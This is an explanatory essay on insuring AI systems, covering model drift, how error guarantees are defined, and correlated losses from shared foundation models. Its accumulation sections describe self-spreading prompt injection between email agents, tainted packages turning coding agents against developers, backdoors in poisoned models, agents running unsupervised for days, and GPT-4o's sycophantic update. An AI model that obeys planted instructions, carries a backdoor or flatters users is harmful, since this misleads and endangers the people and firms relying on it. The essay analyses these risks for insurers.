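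How a policy defines the right answer can also change who carries market risk. A valuation model guaranteed to come within 10% of the final sale price can fail because the market falls before the sale. For a mortgage bank, Munich Re instead describes cover against overvaluing a property on the date of signing, which comes closer to isolating the model's own error. Mortgage lenders have also been exploring insurance for "excess" defaults that result from a model's mistakes rather than a weak economy, according to a Financial Times report summarised on Munich Re's *Generating content with AI* page. Separating the two causes after a recession would be difficult, because defaults would rise even if the model had judged borrowers correctly.

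If Larkfield waits three months for cardholders to dispute payments, Penhale's insurer has complete results for only nine months when a one-year policy comes up for renewal. The insurer may renew at the old price while the filter is failing. The policy should assign each fraud to the date of the order and allow claims for some months after the policy expires. Loan defaults can take years to appear, which may be one reason some insurers are cautious about this business.

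**Retraining.** The insurer examined one version of the filter, but Penhale will probably replace it during the year. Requiring approval for every update would slow the repairs that keep claims down. Allowing any update would leave the insurer covering a model it had not examined. A reasonable compromise is to let Penhale install a new version once it passes an agreed test on recent cases. Bärnreuther said Munich Re looks at how quickly a team can retrain and release a model, and the Covid losses show why that speed matters.

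Adjusting a model's settings is quicker than retraining it but may not be enough. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki found that moving the score at which a model raises an alarm could slow the growth of extreme losses, but only retraining brought them back to their original level.

Insurance can weaken a vendor's incentive to fix drift. If the filter slipped to 93%, Penhale would owe Larkfield $20,000 a month without insurance, so spending $45,000 on retraining would pay for itself in a little over two months. With full insurance, Penhale would save nothing on claims by retraining, though it might still worry about its reputation and its next premium. If Penhale had to bear a quarter of every claim, retraining would take nine months to pay for itself, which is still too slow. Requiring Penhale to start repairs within 30 days of a shortfall would probably work better, provided the insurer could check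 that it had done so.

A fixed payment is quick to settle but can be far from what the customer lost. If TWAICE charged $50 for a battery check (an invented price), a customer would receive $400 for a wrong estimate. One customer might have lost $2,000 by overpaying for a used car because of the estimate, while another might have lost nothing. Barkr's promise to pay the difference matches the loss more closely, but the parties have to agree on what the watch or painting was worth.

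A guarantee can also reward the wrong behaviour. Penhale could meet its 95% promise by refusing every suspicious order, and Larkfield would lose honest customers without receiving a payment. A solar-software vendor insured by Munich Re avoided this by promising both to find every fault and to raise no false alarms. Larkfield should likewise ask for a limit on the share of honest orders the filter refuses.

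### Is drift a matter of chance?

Leung and colleagues judge that model drift meets all six tests of insurability, but a decline in performance the owner can predict is a maintenance cost rather than an accident.

On Penhale's figures, a guarantee of 97% accuracy would fail in about 70% of years, so insuring it would mostly mean paying for maintenance through the insurer. A guarantee of 95% would fail gradually in only 7% of years, and suddenly in perhaps another 3%. Those failures are a matter of chance, even though some decline is nearly certain. Prosiegel likewise describes the insured risk as "errors above expectation". Drift therefore passes the test of chance only if the guaranteed accuracy is well below what the vendor expects at the end of the policy.

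Some of the other marks seem too generous. The insurer can assess gradual decay fairly well, but its estimate for sudden change could easily be wrong by a factor of eight or more. Leung and colleagues also argue that, for the perils they rate as insurable, intentional acts usually come from outside the insured company. That doesn't fit a vendor that puts off retraining. A contract can reduce this problem, but drift doesn't pass the test without one.

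### When there is no single right answer

Errors are harder to define for Larkfield's customer-service agent than for a fraud filter, which is either right or wrong about an order, because two good replies to the same complaint may share few words. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says that aiSure can cover any type of model, including generative AI, but its *Insuring Generative AI* requires the vendor to choose a single task, limit the inputs, define clearly what counts as an error, and test the system on a representative sample. The insurer can then treat each output as right or wrong and price the cover much as it would for a fraud filter.

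This could work for refunds. Staff could check whether the agent applied Larkfield's return rules correctly, and the fall in accuracy from 97% to 91% when Larkfield began selling mattresses would have breached a 95% guarantee. Checking 2,000 decisions a month, at three minutes each and $30 an hour, would cost $3,000 a month. The checkers also have to agree with one another. If two careful employees disagree on 4% of cases, that is twice the two-point gap between the expected accuracy of 97% and the guaranteed 95%. Checkers would probably disagree much more often about a vaguer promise, such as "helpful replies", and the guarantee would be of little use.

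Rented models add another difficulty because the foundation model provider can change them without asking the vendor or its insurer. Munich Re would require closer monitoring of such systems. It also proposes that the insurer could adjust the threshold or the fee, or pause the guarantee, when it expects or detects a significant decline in the underlying model. Pausing protects the insurer but, unlike a fee change, removes the vendor's cover when the vendor is most likely to need it. If the vendor has promised its own customers a full year of accuracy and the insurer pauses after a bad update, the vendor has to pay for any shortfall itself.

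## Could one failure produce claims on many policies at once?

An update to the rented model that makes Larkfield's refund agent less accurate may do the same to every other product running on that model. Claims from all of them could then reach insurers within a few weeks. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for losses on many policies at once from one cause.

Ordinary insurance relies on pooling. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 2% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects 20 claims a year, costing $20 million. If the claims are independent, there will be between about 11 and 29 in most years, so the insurer can set a premium that covers the claims in nearly every year. (These figures, like those in the other examples, are invented.)

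Now suppose a shared cause makes 30% of the policies claim in the same year. That year costs $300 million. Xu and colleagues show why selling more policies doesn't solve this. If q is the yearly chance of such a shock, then as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claim per policy approaches

q(1 − q) × (mean claim with the shock − mean claim without it)².

Selling more policies does not lower this limit on the variance of the average claim. If q, the probability of a shock year, is 1%, and the mean claim per policy is $300,000 in a shock year and $20,000 in any other year, the limit is 0.01 × 0.99 × $280,000². The standard deviation is the square root of that, or about $27,900.

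| Policies | Standard deviation of the average claim, no shared cause | With a 1% yearly chance of the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $14,000 | $31,500 |
| 1,000 | $4,400 | $28,200 |
| 10,000 | $1,400 | $27,900 |
| 100,000 | $440 | $27,900 |

The shock raises expected claims only from $20 million to $22.8 million a year, but being able to pay for the bad year costs much more. If the insurer spends 60% of its premiums on claims, it collects $38 million and is at least $262 million short when the shock comes. Investors who commit to supplying that money might want 8% a year, or about $21 million, which is more than half the premium income.

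The insurer also can't learn q by selling more policies. It learns little more about the chance of a shock from watching a thousand policies for one year than from watching one, because they all go through the same year.

### How many companies depend on one provider

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have more than 80% of the market, which they describe variously as deployments, the market in general, and the enterprise market for foundation model APIs. The last description is the most precise. It covers businesses that pay to use a model through its provider's interface and excludes those that run open-weight models on their own machines. The figure comes from a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

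If the three had equal shares, each would have about 27% of that market, close to the 30% in the example. But a provider's customers use different models for different tasks, and many wouldn't lose enough in a failure to make a claim. A shock that produces claims from 30% of all policyholders is therefore near the pessimistic end of what a failure at one provider would cause.

An insurer's customers may be more or less concentrated among a few model providers than the market is. Testudo's co-founder told S&P Global that his firm considers the customer's base model provider when it prepares a quote. An insurer that collects this information can also count how many policyholders depend on each provider. If the 300 exposed companies in the example were split evenly among three providers that failed independently, a single failure would usually produce 100 shared claims instead of 300.

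Customers that use different models can still share other suppliers. Trout and colleagues say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. They want insurers to map these dependencies, including shared tools and data sources, which they say nobody tracks systematically.

### A flaw in a popular tool

The Agentforce flaw of 2025 affected agents at every company that had built them with that product. Trout and colleagues also cite a family of attacks on AI coding tools and a weakness in MCP, the common standard for connecting tools to models. Researchers found most such flaws before criminals did. But in the attack on Nx, tainted software packages used developers' own agents against them, which shows that criminals can also exploit a shared tool.

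When the vendor runs the product itself, one repair protects every customer. An attacker also has to reach each victim and find something worth taking. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 policyholders use a flawed tool, an attacker reaches half of them before the vendor fixes it, the attack works on 40% of those, and a third of the resulting losses exceed the retention. The insurer would receive 20 extra claims, which would double an ordinary year's cost but total far less than $300 million. Software that customers install and update themselves could remain open to attack for much longer.

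### An injection that spreads between agents

An attacker could plant an instruction for an e-mail agent to copy that same instruction into every message it sends. Any agent that reads one of those messages might then do the same. Researchers have built such attacks in experiments, but Trout and colleagues know of none that has persisted or caused a major loss.

An outbreak grows only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Sol, 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. At that rate, an agent whose messages reach 20 others infects 0.57 of them on average, and the outbreak dies out. Each agent would need to reach 35 others to keep it going. But 2.87% is an average over many different attacks, and an instruction that has fooled one copy of a model will probably fool the next copy too. If it works half the time, reaching three agents is enough for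 the outbreak to grow. Using a variety of models would therefore slow an outbreak, even if none was safer than the others.

A harmless version of this feedback occurred with Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users got the chatbot to play an evil character and posted the results online. Bing picked up those posts in later conversations, which made the character easier to bring out. More recently, researchers documented agents talking and working together for at least nine days without human oversight.

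How far planted instructions spread depends mainly on what an agent may send without approval. Trout and colleagues propose "agent firewalls" to stop such instructions from crossing between companies, and circuit breakers that would slow or isolate groups of agents when they behave strangely, much as stock exchanges halt trading. They estimate that at most fifty people worldwide work full-time on studying failures among interacting agents.

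### Poison in a shared dataset or model

Researchers have planted backdoors in small and medium-sized models through web text, but there is no confirmed case of an attacker using a poisoned foundation model against many companies. A backdoor in such a model would give every deployer the same hidden weakness. The number of claims would depend on who knew the trigger. An attacker who kept it secret might rob a handful of firms, but if it were published, anyone could try it on every firm that uses the model.

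Trout and colleagues argue that this risk is limited because companies replace much of their AI technology every few months. They contrast AI with toxic substances, which can lead to claims long after the exposure. The argument is weaker if developers train the replacement on the same poisoned web pages. It is also weaker for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

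### An update that degrades many products

This has already happened, though on a modest scale. In 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o to make it more agreeable, then withdrew the change about a week later because the model had started to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. Infrastructure bugs that took Anthropic weeks to diagnose also made some of Claude's answers worse that year. A failure in ordinary software was more expensive: a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in July 2024 cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion in direct losses, according to a study that Trout and colleagues cite.

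According to Trout and colleagues, most application developers keep a second provider's model as a backup, and each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways. A backup is most useful in an outage, because everybody notices it. It doesn't help Larkfield while the agent is approving too many refunds unnoticed. Larkfield also can't switch from its fine-tuned model as easily as a company that uses a standard one. If thousands of companies switched at once, the second provider might not have enough capacity.

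A government can also cut off access to a model. Trout and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from June 2026 that the US had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. A foreign company that had built a product on one of them would have needed another model, even though the original still worked.

A court ruling can also increase claims on many policies at once. If an appeal court held deployers responsible for everything their agents do after reading hostile text, the expected cost of every policy covering that liability would rise. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

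### Limits, reinsurance and other people's capital

Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or public support to handle losses from a common shock, however accurately they price each customer. Insurers of AI have started with limits and exclusions.

Leung and colleagues judge that the concentration of foundation models fails three tests of insurability, which are independence, bounded loss and affordable premiums. They call the maximum loss unbounded because the number of companies affected can keep growing. That may be true of the whole market, but policy limits cap what each insurer can pay on the policies it has sold. Limits for AI are mostly in the tens of millions of dollars. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each limited to $1 million a year, can't lose more than $1 billion a year, plus any legal costs outside the limits.

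The effect of a limit also depends on what counts as one loss. Suppose a backdoor causes 40 losses of $30,000 each at Larkfield, whose policy has a retention of $10,000 and a limit of $200,000 per loss. If the losses are separate, the insurer pays $20,000 on each, or $800,000 in total. If they count as one loss because they came from one bad dataset, it pays $200,000. Combining losses would help Larkfield if each were $8,000, because the insurer would again pay $200,000, whereas separate losses would all fall below the retention. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies specify which shared causes combine losses. They note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attack on the World Trade Center's twin towers counted as one event or two.

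Reinsurance can shift much of the loss from a bad year to a reinsurer. Suppose the insurer with 1,000 policies bears the first $40 million of a year's claims and a reinsurer pays the next $200 million. In the year with $300 million in claims, the insurer pays only $100 million. The reinsurer expects to pay about $2 million a year on average, but will charge more than that because it has to keep $200 million available.

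A reinsurer that covers ten such insurers could owe $2 billion at once if their customers all depend on the same provider. Adding an eleventh would increase that loss. Adding hurricane and earthquake cover would help, because a bad model update doesn't make either more likely. A large reinsurer with many unrelated risks can therefore cover this AI risk more cheaply than a specialist that insures nothing else.

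Investors could supply capital through catastrophe bonds, on which they lose their money if a defined event occurs. Leung and colleagues explain that there is no accepted definition of such an event for AI. A public outage might trigger payment even if few companies had lost much, while a silent decline in quality might cause hundreds of claims without triggering payment. They expect arrangements that companies can make for themselves, such as using a second provider, to develop first, with catastrophe bonds coming late and government support last.

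US nuclear power is an example of layered coverage. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest.

### Excluding a provider's failures

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from upstream model failures for now, including outages, systemic defects and invented answers that originate in the foundation model. Larkfield's policy would then not cover the bad update, even though Larkfield can do little to prevent one. The exclusion might also remove cover for prompt injection, because every language model has some weakness to planted text and an insurer could describe a successful injection as a defect in the provider's model. A policy that covers injection and excludes provider failures should state which clause takes priority.

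To apply the exclusion, someone has to separate the provider's errors from the deployer's. Suppose Larkfield's agent wrongly approves a run of mattress refunds. An investigator would need the model version, the record of tool calls and the exact text the model received, including Larkfield's standing instructions and any help pages the agent looked up. The investigator could then run the same text through the rented model without Larkfield's additions.

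One run would not settle it, because output varies from run to run. If the rented model makes the mistake 5% of the time, 20 runs have a 36% chance of missing it, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Both models may also make the mistake. If the rented model errs in 2% of runs and Larkfield's fine-tuned version in 6%, Larkfield's training probably caused most of the bad refunds, but nobody can tell which ones.

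Many deployers would struggle to supply the evidence. A company may save its agent's replies but not the web page the agent read, and the page may have changed since. The provider may also have replaced the model behind the endpoint, so the investigator would be testing a different model. Trout and colleagues call such exclusions effectively unenforceable unless insurers require suitable logs.

Missing logs can hurt the insurer as much as the customer, because in the US an insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies. If 300 customers claim after a bad update and most have poor records, the insurer may have to pay for the event it meant to exclude. Few single claims are large enough to justify a full investigation, but after a shared failure, one careful test of the provider's model could be used for hundreds of claims if the old version is still available.

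### Scenarios with numbers

Insurers use disaster scenarios to decide how much capital and reinsurance they need. Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026) covers four kinds of insurance. Underwriters rated the potential impact highest for professional indemnity, which pays for mistakes in professional services. They rated the product recall scenario "minimal" and the accident and health scenario "low". The association had asked them to assume that the loss was covered, so the ratings leave out disputes over policy wording. The ratings are opinions about how serious a loss might be and don't estimate an insurer's total loss across all its policies.

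Cyber insurers have more practice because they have modelled failures of large cloud companies for years. An older study by Lloyd's and the modelling firm Cyence, which included the hacking of a cloud provider, estimated that a major global attack could cause up to $53 billion in economic losses, according to Insurance Post's *Extreme cyber attack could cost as much as Superstorm Sandy, says Lloyd’s*. Insurers are thought to cover 1% to 10% of total cyber losses, so they would pay between $530 million and $5.3 billion of that. The study concerned cyberattacks rather than AI failures, so its method is more useful here than its loss estimates.

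In July 2026 Trout and colleagues wrote that the industry still needed many such scenarios for AI, and noted that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee had called for similar work. They want each scenario to define the event, explain how losses spread, and estimate the loss an insurer should expect to exceed once in 100 or 250 years.

The choice between 100 and 250 years can greatly change the size of the loss an insurer plans for. If the shock to the 1,000 policies had a yearly chance of 0.5%, or one in 200, the one-in-100-year loss would be about $32 million, which is the loss in a bad year without the shock. The one-in-250-year loss would be about $290 million. An insurer that planned only for the first figure would have no money set aside for the shock.

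### Is accumulation manageable now?

Trout and colleagues think that accumulation from AI is currently low, or manageable through exclusions. Most deployments are narrow, the market is young, and vendors have repaired known flaws before they caused a major loss. But they expect the risk to grow quickly as companies rely more on a few providers and give agents more important work.

Others are more worried. A report by the broker WTW, described in Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026), calls shared dependence the hardest AI risk for insurers because it undermines diversification. One failure could affect thousands of policyholders and several kinds of policy at once. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* lists dependence on outside vendors among the ways AI makes losses larger and more correlated. Leung and colleagues report that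 Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who is also one of Trout's co-authors, told the *Financial Times* that insurers can absorb a very large loss at one company but can't readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Baiju Devani of Armilla, announcing a joint report with the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, said the challenge was "not whether AI will create systemic risk events, but when". Armilla sells AI cover, and brokers earn money from advising on it.

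The optimistic view is reasonable for new policies that name AI, because their insurers chose low limits and can count their customers. It is much less convincing for older policies that don't mention AI, known as silent cover. Trout and colleagues, citing Aon, report that these policies held more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. An insurer that has never asked those customers which models they use can't know how many would claim at once.

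Even where accumulation is manageable, it restricts how much cover companies can buy. Suppose an insurer is prepared to lose $300 million to one failure, and expects such a failure to hit 30% of its policies for their full limits. It can sell 1,000 policies with limits of $1 million, or 20 with limits of $50 million. Trout and colleagues expect the largest deployments to need limits ten to a hundred times higher than today's $50 million. Several insurers could share a $500 million policy, as they do for other large risks, but each share would use up part of what that insurer is prepared to lose to the same provider.
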